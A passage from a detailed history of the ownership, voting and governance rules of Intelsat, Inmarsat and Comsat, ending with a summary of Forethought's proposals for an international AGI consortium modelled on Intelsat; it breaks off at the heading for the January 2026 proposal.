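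ITSO also watches over what its members call their "Common Heritage", the orbital positions and radio frequencies that Intelsat acquired before the sale. The company uses them, but it needs governments to license them and keep them registered with the ITU. When a government gives up a registration, ITSO can lose one of the few assets it can use to hold the company to its promises.

ITSO's members tried to prevent this in March 2007, when the Assembly approved an amendment to the treaty. Under the amendment, if the company gives up a Common Heritage frequency, misuses it or goes bankrupt, governments may license that frequency only to an operator that has signed a public services agreement. Enough states had ratified the amendment by October 2016, after approvals from Nepal and Sri Lanka, and it took effect on 16 January 2017. Under the original time limit of eighteen months, it would have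 lapsed in 2008. It came too late for at least two positions. ITSO reported the loss of one in 2015, and four days before the amendment took effect, the American authorities asked the ITU to cancel the registration of the other.

The satellite operator SES announced in April 2024 that it would buy Intelsat for 3.1 billion dollars. When the FCC asked for comments, ITSO said the purchase seemed likely to help Intelsat keep its promises, according to Communications Daily's *SES/Intelsat Deal Sees Suggestions of C-Band Conditions* (2024). ITSO also complained that Intelsat had not provided enough money for ITSO's work in recent years. In June 2025, shareholders with 99.99 per cent of the votes approved the sale, and Intelsat (2025) said that its parent company, Intelsat S.A., would go into liquidation once the deal closed.

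SES completed the purchase later that year. ITSO has no satellites or investment shares of its own, and it has relied on funding from the company it is supposed to supervise. Its strongest leverage over a new owner is an American commitment connected with a 2008 FCC decision. For licensing purposes, the United States will treat a company as Intelsat's successor only if that company takes on the obligations of the Public Services Agreement.

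## 1976 to 1999: Inmarsat adapts the formula to shipping

Intelsat's formula relied on both ends of a telephone call being on land, where each country's telephone company could account for its own traffic. But ships move, and many fly the flag of a country where their owners have never lived. When governments adapted the formula for shipping in the mid-1970s, they had to decide which country a ship's calls belonged to, because this would determine who paid for the satellites and who had the votes.

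### Why ships got a separate organisation

Ships far from land depended on shortwave radio. The French senator d'Aillières (1979), in *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères*, wrote that connections were hard to make, the sound was often bad and calls broke off. Shortwave frequencies were also crowded, and long-distance traffic with ships had grown considerably in about ten years. Satellites would give shipping new frequencies and a direct radio path, which would make an automatic network practical.

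Intelsat could in principle have offered this service, but the countries with the most ships were not always those with the most telephone traffic, and the Soviet Union, which had a very large fleet, had stayed out of Intelsat. This is probably why governments negotiated through the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping. Fifty-two states took part in three sessions between April 1975 and September 1976, according to the French government's ratification bill, *Projet de loi autorisant la ratification de la Convention* (Sénat, 1979).

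In 1964 Soviet officials had objected to American control based on telephone traffic. A formula based on shipping was much more favourable to them. The Soviet Union, together with the Soviet republics of Byelorussia and Ukraine, received 11 per cent of the initial shares, the third-largest holding. Both republics also joined separately as Parties, so Moscow could count on three votes in the Assembly, where each state had one. The French bill cited the membership of most socialist countries and the absence of American predominance as differences from Intelsat. Inmarsat's arrangements removed the objection the Soviet government had raised in 1964, though they do not prove what it was thinking.

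Inmarsat had no legal monopoly because some countries, especially the United States, firmly opposed one. But d'Aillières expected it to have a monopoly in practice, since nearly every country with a space industry would probably be a member.

### The initial shares

Inmarsat needed provisional shares until it had traffic to measure. An annex to the Operating Agreement listed them, and the United Nations Treaty Series also records when each state joined.

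| State | Initial share (%) | Joined |
|---|---:|---|
| United States | 17.00 | February 1979 |
| United Kingdom | 12.00 | April 1979 |
| Soviet Union, Byelorussia and Ukraine | 11.00 | March 1979 |
| Norway | 9.50 | October 1978 |
| Japan | 8.45 | November 1977 |
| Italy | 4.37 | July 1979 |
| France | 3.50 | Later |
| West Germany | 3.50 | Later |
| Greece | 3.50 | July 1979 |
| Netherlands | 3.50 | June 1979 |
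| Canada | 3.20 | May 1979 |
| Spain | 2.50 | September 1978 |
| Sweden | 2.30 | June 1979 |
| Denmark | 2.10 | May 1979 |
| Australia | 2.00 | March 1979 |
| India | 2.00 | June 1978 |
| Brazil | 1.50 | July 1979 |
| Kuwait | 1.48 | February 1977 |
| Poland | 1.48 | July 1979 |
| 21 other states, together | 6.57 | Various |

The entries add up to 101.45, so the annex required Inmarsat to scale the shares to a total of 100. Norway's share was nearly three times that of France or West Germany, which would have been very unlikely in Intelsat. The French government explained that its 3.5 per cent reflected the expected needs of its merchant fleet.

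### A treaty that five states could stop

The Convention was to take effect sixty days after states with 95 per cent of the initial shares had joined. If it had not taken effect by 3 September 1979, 36 months after opening for signature, it never would. The 95 per cent threshold protected early members from having to pay for large investors that stayed away. It also meant that any state with more than about 5 per cent could stop the project by not joining. The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union, Norway and Japan each had enough to do so alone. Italy could have done so with a partner as small as Argentina, which had 0.75 per cent.

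The negotiators had foreseen the danger and let signatories take larger initial shares than the annex gave them if the convention was still not in force after 24 months. Willing countries could then fill the gap left by absent ones. When Italy signed, it declared that it would consider it illegal for anyone to take its share before the deadline and would claim the share back. It dropped this declaration when it ratified.

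Ratification was slow. According to the French bill, fifteen states with about 25 per cent of the shares had ratified by the first days of 1979. The United Nations record shows only seven at that point, with a combined 24.42 per cent. Canada became the fifteenth on 17 May.

The provision for larger shares seems to have saved the treaty. The Convention took effect on 16 July 1979, so its members must have held 95 per cent of the shares sixty days earlier, on the day Canada joined. But the original list gave those fifteen states only 71.72 points. Some members must have agreed to take larger shares to supply the rest, roughly a quarter of the total. Even by 5 July, the last day to reach 95 per cent in time for the deadline, the original shares of all the states that had joined came to only 79.95 points.

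France was still not a member in October. D'Aillières complained that parliament had received the texts far too late, although everyone had known the deadline for three years. Formally, a listed country that missed the September deadline lost the right to its listed share, and the Council would decide what share it got.

### Which country does a ship's call belong to?

Inmarsat could have credited each call to the country whose ground station handled it, but then the few countries with stations would have owned nearly everything. Article V of the Operating Agreement instead divided each call into two equal parts. The ship part went to the Signatory of the country under whose authority the ship sailed, normally its flag state. The land part went to the Signatory of the country where the call began or ended. A Signatory's share was therefore

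*s* = 100 × (*f* + *l*) ÷ 2*U*

where *f* is the charges for traffic with ships under its flag, *l* is the charges for traffic that began or ended on its territory, and *U* is the total for all Signatories.

If a Norwegian ship called an office in Hamburg through a ground station in Britain, half the charge counted for Norway, half for West Germany and none for Britain. If the ship called Oslo instead, the whole charge counted for Norway. Oil rigs and similar structures counted as ships.

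Flags of convenience remained a problem. Many shipowners register their vessels in a country such as Liberia, where taxes are low and rules are light, and run the business from elsewhere. The flag state may have thousands of ships but few people who telephone them. Under the basic formula, its telephone company or ministry would have to supply capital for calls between, say, a Greek captain and a Greek office.

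Article V therefore let any Signatory whose ship part was more than 20 times its land part apply to the Council for a smaller share. Inmarsat would then count the Signatory's use as twice its land part, as if the two parts were equal, or give it a share of 0.1 per cent if that was higher.

Suppose a hypothetical flag-of-convenience state has a ship part of 6 per cent of all use and a land part of 0.2 per cent, a ratio of 30 to 1. Without the rule, its share would be 6.2 per cent, and it would owe 12.4 million dollars if Inmarsat called up capital to its initial ceiling of 200 million dollars. If the state applied for the reduction, its share would fall to 0.4 per cent and its bill to 800,000 dollars.

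The Council would then offer the other 5.8 points to Signatories that wanted larger shares, though none could increase its share by more than half this way. Inmarsat would divide any remainder among the members roughly in proportion to their shares.

The cut-off was abrupt. A state with the same land part and a ship part of 4 per cent would be exactly at 20 to 1 and have to keep a share of 4.2 per cent, but a few more calls from its ships would let it drop to 0.4 per cent. A Signatory didn't have to apply for the reduction, so a flag state that wanted influence over the satellites could pay for its full share and keep the votes.

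The negotiators apparently did not expect Liberia to want this. Liberia had one of the largest merchant fleets in the world, but its initial share was 0.10 per cent, the same as the minimum in the 20-to-1 rule. Panama was not on the list of initial shares. D'Aillières thought the share of states that encouraged flags of convenience looked very small. It was small compared with their fleets, but the shipowners' home countries still got votes from the land half of the calls.

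### Limits on sudden change

The initial shares were to last until two or three years after satellites were in use over the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian Oceans. Inmarsat would then reset the shares annually based on a full year of traffic, whereas Intelsat's annual resets used only six months.

No reset could raise a Signatory's share by more than half of its initial share, or cut it by more than half of its current share, so a large fall could take effect faster than a large rise. A Signatory that started with 2 per cent and whose use jumped to 7 per cent could gain only one point per reset, and would reach 7 per cent at the fifth. A Signatory whose use fell from 8 per cent to 1 per cent could get there in three resets, by way of 4 and 2.

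Read literally, this limit was hard on the smallest members. A member that started at 0.05 per cent could add only 0.025 percentage points a year and would need 38 resets to reach 1 per cent. It could grow faster by requesting shares that the rules had left unallocated, but these too could add no more than half of its current share.

The limits gave ministries and telephone companies time to find the money, a problem that had worried several governments in the Intelsat talks. But they also let investment shares fall behind use of the system, which could revive the disputes over charges that frequent resets were meant to prevent.

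### Eighteen seats by share and four by election

The Council had 22 representatives. Eighteen came from the Signatories, or groups of Signatories, with the largest shares. The Assembly elected the other four, whatever their shares, to give a fair spread of regions "with due regard to the interests of the developing countries". An elected Signatory could also represent other Signatories from its region if they agreed.

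d'Aillières worked out who would fill the eighteen seats if every listed state joined, and ended with India, Brazil and Kuwait. He overlooked a tie. Poland had the same share as Kuwait, and the Convention gave seats to both in such a case, even if that meant a Council of 23.

If the Council could not agree unanimously, a decision of substance needed a majority of the representatives, who also had to hold at least two-thirds of the voting weight. Intelsat's Board, by contrast, could pass a decision by weight with as few as four Governors in favour. On Inmarsat's Council of 22, eleven representatives could block a proposal however little they had invested. The seven smallest holders in d'Aillières's list, who had 13.88 points between them, could have done so with the four elected members.

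Opponents with more than a third of the voting weight could also block a proposal. Under the initial shares, the United States and Britain together fell just short of that threshold, but they could have reached it with the Soviet Union, Norway or Japan. The Soviet Union and its two republics, together with Poland, East Germany, Bulgaria and Cuba, would have had only 13.88 points, so they needed partners from outside the bloc to block a proposal.

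Inmarsat had no equivalent of Intelsat's Meeting of Signatories. Inmarsat's Council could raise the capital ceiling itself, whereas in Intelsat a third of the Signatories, each with one vote, could block any large increase. Small members of Inmarsat could defend their interests only on the Council, and only if they had seats there.

### The 25 per cent cap

A Signatory could normally cast no more than 25 per cent of the total votes in Inmarsat. According to both French documents, this limit was meant to prevent one investor from controlling the Council. Under Article 14 of the Convention, a Signatory with a larger share could either offer the excess investment to the other members or keep it and lose the extra votes, which the Council would divide equally among all the other representatives.

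If members asked for more shares than were on offer, they could agree on how to divide them. Otherwise the Council would divide the shares in proportion to the requests. No member could raise its share above 25 per cent this way. D'Aillières believed the system favoured the transfer of shares to the least advantaged states, but the Convention gave those states no priority.

If nobody took the excess, the large holder could vote with all of it. The table shows the possible results for a Signatory with 34 per cent, assuming every member is represented on the Council.

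| What happens to the 9 points above the cap | Capital (%) | Votes (%) | Can it block alone? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| It offers them and others take them all | 25 | 25 | No |
| It offers them and others take 4 | 30 | 30 | No |
| It offers them and nobody takes any | 34 | 34 | Yes |
| It doesn't offer them | 34 | 25 | No |

A Signatory at the cap couldn't block a proposal alone because the others held 75 per cent, more than the two-thirds they needed. To defeat it by voting share, the Signatory needed allies who together held more than 8.33 per cent. At Intelsat, a member at the 40 per cent cap needed only three allies of any size.

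The cap was a percentage of all shares in Inmarsat, but the two-thirds rule counted only the shares represented on the Council. A member with 25 per cent could therefore have blocked a decision alone if the Council had represented less than three-quarters of the shares. This was never likely, because the eighteen largest holders on the initial list had about 92 per cent.

The only way to stop a large holder from voting with unsold shares was to buy them. At a valuation of $200 million, the nine percentage points in the example would have cost $18 million. The buyers alone would have paid for a benefit that every member shared, so each member had a reason to leave the purchase to others.

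The cap also did not stop large members from acting together. Three large investors with more than a third of the voting weight between them could block any Council decision, which Intelsat's rules had prevented. The cap did not apply to amendments either. An amendment needed acceptance by two-thirds of the states, representing two-thirds of the investment shares, so a state whose Signatory held 34 per cent of the shares could block one even if that Signatory had only 25 per cent of the Council votes.

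### Aircraft and vehicles, added later

The treaties of 1976 covered ships only. Amendments adopted in 1985 added aircraft and took effect on 13 October 1989. The *Amendments To The Operating Agreement On The International Maritime Satellite Organization (Inmarsat)* treated an aircraft's half of a call like a ship's, attributing it to the country under whose authority the aircraft flew. The 20-to-1 rule now applied to the ratio of combined ship and aircraft traffic to the land part.

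The amended Convention gave Inmarsat's new aircraft business less protection than its maritime business. A member planning a separate maritime satellite system still had to notify Inmarsat, so that the other members could consider whether the system would cause serious economic harm. The members didn't extend this duty to systems for aircraft.

Further amendments, adopted in 1989 to cover mobile stations on land, such as those in vehicles, took effect only in July 1997. In December 1994 the Assembly adopted an amendment changing the organization's name to the International Mobile Satellite Organization. The amendment never formally took effect, but the new name came into use anyway.

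### The sale of 1999

GAO's *Competition Issues in International Satellite Communications* (1996) described Inmarsat as the only global provider of mobile satellite services, with 70 per cent of its business at sea. Other companies planned to start worldwide services for users on land within a few years. The United States wanted a restructuring that would bring in outside investors, but the other members gave its proposals little support. Would-be competitors feared that Inmarsat's frequencies and its access to national markets would pass to an affiliate largely owned by Inmarsat and its Signatories.

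A State Department official told GAO that almost all members of Intelsat and Inmarsat wanted to keep some intergovernmental body to guarantee the original services. The 1999 settlement fits that wish. It transferred Inmarsat's assets and business to Inmarsat Ltd. without restriction, but governments kept the right to supervise the company's safety services.

Once Inmarsat was a company, its owners could trade shares by agreement. In September 2000, the Norwegian telephone company Telenor more than doubled its stake, from 6.8 to 15 per cent, by buying shares from Lockheed Martin, which had taken over Comsat. The old limits had been designed to prevent such a large increase in a single step. Lockheed Martin's stake fell from just over 22 per cent to about 14, and Telenor became the largest owner. Telenor (2001) described 15 per cent as the maximum that any one owner could hold.

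Norway's stake in Inmarsat had fallen from 9.5 per cent in 1976 to 6.8 before the purchase, while Comsat's old stake was larger in 2000 than the 17 per cent listed in 1976. The American share of Intelsat, by contrast, had fallen from 61 per cent to about 20. A formula based on use seems to reduce the leading member's share mainly when that member starts with most of the traffic. However, the figures for 2000 are stakes in a private company and may reflect earlier purchases as well as use. The American stake in Inmarsat was below 25 per cent at both dates, so the cap would not have limited its votes.

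### What the treaty body kept

The organisation that remained, IMSO, has no satellites or investment shares. Its main task, under the *Convention on the International Mobile Satellite Organization*, is to make sure that satellite companies provide their part of the Global Maritime Distress and Safety System, the international arrangements through which ships call for help. Each company signs a Public Services Agreement with IMSO. The Convention's current text applies to every company whose system the International Maritime Organization, the renamed shipping agency, has recognised, so Inmarsat no longer has a special position.

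The Council disappeared along with the investment shares. Each state has one vote in the Assembly, which decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of those voting. A Public Services Agreement counts as approved by the Assembly unless more than a third of the Parties object in writing within three months. IMSO also coordinates a long-range ship-tracking system. Like ITSO, it depends on the industry it supervises, because the satellite companies and the tracking data centres pay its costs.

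Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, records Haiti and Somalia as new members in November 2025. The Convention they accepted still contains the clause that brings it into force once states with 95 per cent of the "initial investment shares" have joined.

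## Companies and ministries as voting members

Most of the people who cast the weighted votes worked for telephone companies or for ministries of posts and telephones. According to FCC data that GAO published in 1996, governments owned 83 per cent of Intelsat's Signatories and had a stake in another 11 per cent. Intelsat had 139 members, so only about eight Signatories could have been entirely private. One of these was Comsat, which had the most votes.

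Papers for INTELSAT's *Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements for the International Telecommunications Satellite Consortium* (1969) give an idea of the early mix of companies and government bodies. They mention contracts for satellite capacity with the British Postmaster General, who was a government minister, with Australia's Overseas Telecommunications Commission, and with the Spanish Telephone Company, which had both state and private shareholders.

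### What the state was responsible for

Under Article 4 of Inmarsat's *Convention on the International Maritime Satellite Organization* (1976), a state's domestic law governed its relations with the body it had designated as Signatory. The state had to give its Signatory appropriate guidance and instructions, and make sure that the Signatory did not violate the state's treaty obligations. But the state was not liable for what the Signatory owed under the Operating Agreement.

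A government protected its treasury by designating a company to sign Inmarsat's Operating Agreement. If the company owed 2 million dollars towards a new satellite and went bankrupt, Inmarsat could not bill the government. Had the government signed the agreement itself, it would have owed the money. Gleason (1997), in *Testimony of Acting Associate Administrator Gleason on International Satellite Reform*, told the US Senate that the fundamental reason for creating Inmarsat was to improve safety at sea without cost to the participating governments.

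The United States needed a statute to tell its voting member how to vote, because that member was a company with shareholders and not a ministry that a minister could direct.

### Comsat's owners and directors

The U.S. Congress's *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* limited the carriers to a combined half of Comsat's shares, and any other shareholder or group to 10 per cent. In 1964 the shares went to 163 carriers and more than 130,000 individual shareholders, according to COMSAT. AT&T held about 29 per cent of the ten million shares, or 58 per cent of the carriers' half.

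No carrier could vote for more than three candidates, so AT&T could not fill all six of the carriers' seats on the board. The six directors meant to represent the public answered only to members of the public who had bought shares, and those shareholders could gain from high satellite charges that international callers would have to pay.

AT&T was Comsat's largest shareholder, one of its main customers and an owner of competing cables. Congress seems to have foreseen some of this conflict of interest, because it barred carriers from counting their Comsat shares among the assets on which regulators let them earn a return from telephone customers. The conflict largely ended when AT&T sold its shares in 1973. By 1977 the carriers together held less than 1 per cent of Comsat. The amended Act made the carriers' six board seats depend on how many shares they held (JAXA, Japan's space agency, reproduces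 the text).

The government had stronger means of control than the three directors the President appointed. Comsat needed the FCC's approval to borrow money, issue more shares or make substantial additions to the system. The FCC also regulated Comsat's prices and rate of return. An ordinary company could have refused an unprofitable route, but if the Secretary of State decided that the national interest required a satellite link to a particular country, the FCC had to start proceedings to make Comsat and the carriers provide it.

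### How Washington told Comsat to vote

The Act made the President responsible for supervising Comsat's dealings with foreign governments and international bodies to keep them consistent with American foreign policy. Congress had considered giving the government a smaller role. A former official told the COMSAT History Project that an earlier draft left Comsat to work out the basis for international cooperation and inform the State Department, which could then offer advice.

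Comsat's votes came with the capital it supplied, but by the 1990s officials from the State Department, the Commerce Department and the FCC heard from the company and then decided together how it should vote.

Memos from November 1968, filed under *INTELSAT Conference; Your Meeting with Leonard Marks on November 6, 1968*, show how officials used this power. The officials discussed European satellites and who should attend a proposed assembly of Intelsat's members. O'Connell, the White House telecommunications official, wanted Comsat to vote for admitting only the members themselves, which were often telephone companies or agencies, and not government representatives in their place. He feared that governments would make the assembly too powerful and undermine Intelsat as a commercial, non-political body. In effect, he was proposing that the US government use its control of Comsat to keep other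 governments out, but they eventually got their assembly.

The American agencies did not always agree on who could give the instructions. Asher Ende, a former FCC official, told the COMSAT History Project that in the early years the agencies had defined their roles "without any fight for turf". But Staats (1978), the head of GAO, told Congress in *Greater Coordination and a More Effective Policy Needed for International Telecommunications Facilities* that the FCC and the State Department had disagreed about their authority over Comsat's votes on satellites. They had then agreed on a procedure for sending instructions without settling who had final authority or which matters the instructions should cover.

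This caused trouble when Intelsat wanted new satellites. The FCC was supposed to hear the interested parties before it licensed Comsat to take part, but Intelsat's Board of Governors might not wait. In one case the FCC told Comsat it had no objection to a proposed satellite before ruling on the licence. Staats thought the FCC might have lost its chance to refuse and denied other companies their right to be heard. Intelsat approved one new satellite in September 1976, over a year before the FCC endorsed it in its plan for the North Atlantic.

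Staats proposed giving the FCC the final say on regulatory matters and the President the final say on foreign policy. The President could also overrule the FCC if there was a clear, overriding national interest.

### When the company's interests and the public's differed

In an early clash in March 1964, the State Department put off joint talks with the European governments because Comsat objected. Chayes recorded that the company approved the text of his reply to Ortona, the European spokesman. The letter attributed the delay partly to Comsat's upcoming prospectus and share sale. Later that month, when Chayes accepted a joint meeting, he asked to hold it in Europe because of "problems of publicity" connected with the share sale.

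Comsat's role as manager caused another dispute. At the 1969 conference, the Swiss complained that governments were "dependent on a private corporation controlled by local law" because Comsat signed Intelsat's contracts. If a manufacturer broke a contract, the other owners could make a claim only through Comsat. The Swiss wanted Intelsat to be a legal person, like the World Bank, so that it could own satellites and sue in its own name.

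The American delegation replied that businesses used agents all the time and that the arrangement had worked. Contractors might even prefer it, since they could hold the members liable. The Americans also argued that Comsat could lose tax deductions if Intelsat had a separate legal status, including deductions for its share of the depreciation on the satellites. Comsat's tax bill was a weak reason for other countries to accept a legal structure they disliked. The permanent agreements gave Intelsat legal personality.

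In 1979 the FCC expressed concern that Comsat's expansion into other businesses might interfere with its duties to Intelsat. In 1980 the FCC proposed splitting Comsat into two companies, one of which would have handled Intelsat and the other everything else.

### The only American seller

Comsat was the only company that could buy capacity directly from Intelsat and Inmarsat and resell it in the United States, so television networks and telephone companies that wanted to use those satellites had to pay Comsat's price. An unsigned table, *Comparison of Intelsat and Comsat Rates* (1991), lists a voice circuit for which Intelsat charged 390 dollars a month and Comsat charged 610, a mark-up of 56 per cent. The mark-ups on a data circuit and a video channel were 41 and 40 per cent. The table is in a file about a company that later became PanAmSat, Comsat's main American competitor.

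Comsat had to pay its staff and other costs out of these mark-ups. But Intelsat's price already covered the satellites and a return for the Signatories that had paid for them, so the extra 220 dollars for a voice circuit had to pay only for what Comsat added. The table does not break down Comsat's costs, so it does not show whether the mark-up was fair.

American regulators protected Comsat in other ways too. From 1966, Comsat had to own half of every American ground station that worked with Intelsat, until the FCC dropped the rule in 1984. From 1971 to 1988, the FCC also expected AT&T to keep a reasonable balance between cables and satellites on its transatlantic routes. This policy was meant to help Intelsat, but it also guaranteed business for Comsat.

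PanAmSat's predecessors sued in 1989, alleging that Comsat had worked with other Signatories to suppress competition. The courts ruled that Comsat was immune from suit for its conduct as a Signatory. They let PanAmSat pursue claims about Comsat's conduct as an ordinary carrier, but in September 1996 a judge dismissed these for lack of evidence. The courts did not examine whether Comsat's conduct as a Signatory was anticompetitive. Congress later removed Comsat's immunity. According to the U.S. Code's *Signatory role*, Comsat has no privileges or immunities under American law based on having been a Signatory.

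Comsat defended its record mainly by pointing to results. On its fifteenth anniversary, in 1978, it said a call from New York to London had cost 12 dollars before Early Bird and now cost 5 dollars or less. The newest satellites could carry 6,000 calls, compared with Early Bird's 240. Better technology would probably have lowered prices under another arrangement too, but these were large gains for a system that many people had considered too risky for a private company alone.

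Comsat later argued that it no longer had much of a monopoly. It told GAO that its share of the international telephone market had fallen from about 34 per cent in 1987–88 to about 25 per cent in 1996, and that Intelsat had to serve every country at uniform prices, while its competitors did not. This argument was fairly strong for telephone calls, because the FCC also found substantial competition on most routes, largely from cables. It was weaker for live television across oceans, because broadcasters often needed capacity at short notice and Intelsat had far more to spare than anyone else.

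By 1996 more than 70 countries let some customers buy directly from Intelsat, though some allowed only designated companies to do so. The United States did not allow it, and Gleason explained that the government preferred to encourage competing satellites. American law therefore still protected a private Signatory's position as sole seller after many countries with state telephone monopolies had begun to allow direct purchases. The FCC changed its policy in 1999 to permit direct access, which the FCC (2000) described as letting other users contract with Intelsat at the rates Signatories paid.

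### BT, Cable and Wireless and Hong Kong

Britain's Signatory in Inmarsat was BT, the former state telephone monopoly, which held an investment share of 15.14 per cent in February 1988. Calls from ships registered in Hong Kong, then a British territory, accounted for 1.35 percentage points of that share.

The Cable and Wireless group, not BT, paid the 4.63 million dollars for that part. The group ran Hong Kong's international telephone service. At the same valuation, all of Inmarsat's investment came to about 343 million dollars, and BT's own 13.79 percent share was worth about 47 million.

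The Convention gave votes to the representatives of Signatories, and Cable and Wireless was not a Signatory. BT's representative cast the whole 15.14 per cent, including the part that Cable and Wireless had financed. In return, Cable and Wireless could send people to Council meetings as alternates on the British team. The Hong Kong government could have joined the British delegation to the Assembly, but had seen no practical need to. It dealt with Inmarsat directly only on routine matters, such as ordering publications.

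British officials said that BT took Hong Kong's interests fully into account. They may well have been right, since most decisions about ship communications would have affected British and Hong Kong ships in the same way. But BT also competed in Britain with Cable and Wireless, which owned Mercury, BT's main challenger. If the two companies had disagreed about a new satellite, Cable and Wireless could not have cast its 1.35 points against BT. It would have had to rely on persuasion or on the British government.

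Hong Kong might not have gained a seat on the Council by becoming a separate Signatory. On the initial list of 1976, the smallest investment share that earned a seat was 1.48 per cent. As part of the British team, Hong Kong's investors at least attended Council meetings.

At Intelsat, Britain tried to give companies other than the Signatory a more formal position. Gleason cited Cable and Wireless and Chile's Chilesat as companies that could invest in Intelsat directly. Britain also proposed letting a country have several Signatories. The Assembly approved this in 1995, but not enough states had ratified it by the time Gleason testified in 1997.

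### What the organisations gained from their owners

Because telephone companies and ministries did the investing, both organisations had owners who understood the service. These owners ran the networks at each end of the satellite link and could estimate how much capacity they would need. A Signatory that voted for an expensive satellite also had to pay its share of the cost, so it had more reason to be careful than a diplomat would have had. Private shareholders supplied the American share of the capital, so Congress did not have to appropriate it.

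The commercial discipline was weaker than in an ordinary company. Comsat had shareholders to satisfy, but the FCC limited its return and the law gave it a captive market. Many other Signatories were state monopolies that could pass high satellite costs on to their callers. They also had political aims. In 1983 GAO noted that foreign telephone authorities might want to support employment or subsidise the postal service, and that they were typically uninterested in, if not opposed to, American efforts to promote competition.

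Gleason summarised a study by the economist Leonard Waverman of who benefited from Intelsat's low prices. Seventy-three countries relied solely on satellites for their international links, and in all of them the Signatory was a state monopoly. Nothing obliged these monopolies to pass on a low wholesale price, and many charged some of the highest rates in the world for international calls. The benefit of Intelsat's uniform price, which its supporters defended as help for poor countries, could therefore go to those countries' telephone ministries as revenue. Some of that revenue may have paid for local telephones or the post, but Waverman noted that in many of these countries the proportion of people with a telephone had not risen much in two decades.

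### Did Signatories protect their monopolies?

Many Signatories were in a position to block competitors. According to the FCC's data, 71 per cent of Intelsat's Signatories were also the regulators that decided which satellite companies could operate in their countries, and another 14 per cent had ties to the regulator. So in roughly 118 of the 139 member countries, a new competitor had to ask permission from one of Intelsat's owners or from a related body.

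Satellite companies told GAO that some countries licensed only ground stations that worked with Intelsat. Other countries charged very high fees for small dishes, refused connections to the telephone network or withheld radio frequencies. After more than ten years of trying, PanAmSat still had access to fewer countries than Intelsat had members. Globalstar, which was planning a satellite telephone service, had found partners in many countries, but very few of them had obtained licences.

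Comsat objected that GAO had not checked the rules country by country, and GAO admitted it had not had time. Much of GAO's evidence came from companies that wanted to take business from Intelsat. Some of its other interviews support Comsat. Several American broadcasters said that restrictions on regional television had become less of a problem and that they could usually choose among satellites. But they also said that prices in Europe, where governments or dominant telephone companies owned many of the satellites, were far higher than in most other regions.

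The Signatories could also use Intelsat's procedures against a competitor. Columbia Communications, an American company, leased capacity on a NASA satellite close to a position that Intelsat wanted to use. Intelsat ruled that the satellite would cause unacceptable interference if it stayed there longer than planned. The FCC concluded in 1996 that Intelsat's real objection was that the position was too valuable to give up for another four years, and let Columbia continue temporarily. Comsat denied that money had played any part in the ruling.

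Inmarsat's Signatories had a newer conflict of interest. According to GAO, Inmarsat set up an affiliate called ICO in 1994 to serve handheld satellite telephones, and this worried ICO's would-be competitors. Many of the Signatories that owned part of ICO would also help decide whether its competitors got frequencies. ICO adopted rules meant to ensure fair competition, but its competitors pointed out that these rules did not bind the Signatories as regulators.

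The evidence that the Signatories slowed reform is stronger. Gleason recalled that the response at Intelsat was hostile when the United States decided in 1984 to license competing systems. An FCC official told GAO that the FCC had at first barred the new companies from the public telephone network because Intelsat would not otherwise have approved them. However, the other members were defending the treaty's test of economic harm, which Gleason traced to American demands in the 1960s and early 1970s, when Washington was trying to keep a single global system.

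In 1994 Comsat proposed turning both organisations into fully commercial companies, but the other Signatories showed little interest. They also strongly resisted the later American plan to limit them to a fifth of a new company. Developing countries genuinely feared losing service, which explains some of this reluctance, but not why Inmarsat's members showed so little interest in an American amendment that would have committed them to open their markets to all satellite companies on equal terms. A more likely reason is that they wanted to protect their telephone monopolies at home.

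By 2000 the argument was about who would set the terms of privatisation. As Congress prepared its own conditions, Intelsat's Board took steps towards an emergency meeting of the member states and an arbitration tribunal, according to SpaceNews. It warned that the United States might face expulsion if the tribunal found a treaty violation. The Board also told Intelsat's management to look harder for a base for the private company outside the United States. After the sale in 2001, a Bermuda company owned the satellites (FCC 2002).

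## 2025 and 2026: proposals for an AI consortium modelled on Intelsat

Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to very advanced AI, has made two proposals for developing AGI in an international consortium. Its March 2025 report argued that Intelsat's early years were a promising model. In January 2026 William MacAskill, a philosopher there, proposed specific members, shares and voting rules, and drafted a treaty in plain English.

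### Why Intelsat rather than CERN or the Manhattan Project

Earlier writers on an international AGI project mostly used the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or CERN, the European physics laboratory, as their model. Forethought expected people to use AGI mainly for commercial purposes, so it considered Intelsat, a strategically important business, a closer match.

Forethought concluded from the history that such a project can work, since Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969, five years after its founders signed, and kept a near-monopoly for more than a decade. It also concluded that the United States and its allies both gained more than if the Americans had acted alone, even though the Americans kept primary control. In an AGI project, the United States could gain allied researchers and resources, and its work would look more legitimate abroad. The allies would get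 access to the technology and a say in its use.

A joint project might also change what gets built. Forethought argued that without Intelsat, AT&T would probably have run a monopoly with medium-altitude satellites, serving mainly rich countries. The American government used Intelsat to get satellites in a 24-hour orbit instead. An AI consortium could similarly fund safe applications, create a market for them and prohibit dangerous ones.

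Forethought also followed Intelsat's 1964 example in recommending that negotiators start with a few allies, sign interim terms and settle the rest later. It thought speed would matter a lot if AGI was less than five years away. It accepted that the United States might not offer to renegotiate if, unlike in 1964, it expected its lead to grow.

Forethought looked mainly at Intelsat's early history and said little about what happened after 1973. It did not claim that a joint project was the right way to develop AGI, or that Intelsat was clearly a better model than CERN.

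### Four differences from satellites

Forethought conceded that AGI differs from communications satellites in several ways, including the size of the gains. It put the satellite communications market at about 23 billion dollars and the AI market at more than 600 billion. It expected larger gains to make agreement easier, because even a small fraction would be worth a great deal to an ally. This seems only partly right, because larger gains also give a country that thinks it can succeed alone more reason not to share them.

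AGI would also matter more to armed forces, for intelligence, cyberattacks, drones and weapons research. American arms export rules already made it hard for Intelsat to obtain technical information from military satellite programmes. Forethought therefore proposed keeping membership small, perhaps limited to the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing group of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Other countries could join with less access to the technology.

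Private companies, rather than governments, develop the leading AI models and own almost all the specialised chips. Forethought expected governments to become more involved as AI grew more expensive and more important militarily, but did not know how soon. Until then, the US government has less to offer partners than it had in 1964, when it controlled the rockets that launched satellites. It would first have to buy into, hire or compel companies that already have their own investors.

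The last difference favours the allies. The United States needed no foreign technology for its satellites, but for AI it depends on ASML in the Netherlands, whose machines print the most advanced chips, and on TSMC in Taiwan, which manufactures them. Forethought noted that the 1964 talks went quickly partly because the allies were weak, so stronger allies might get better terms but take longer to agree.

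### The proposal of January 2026

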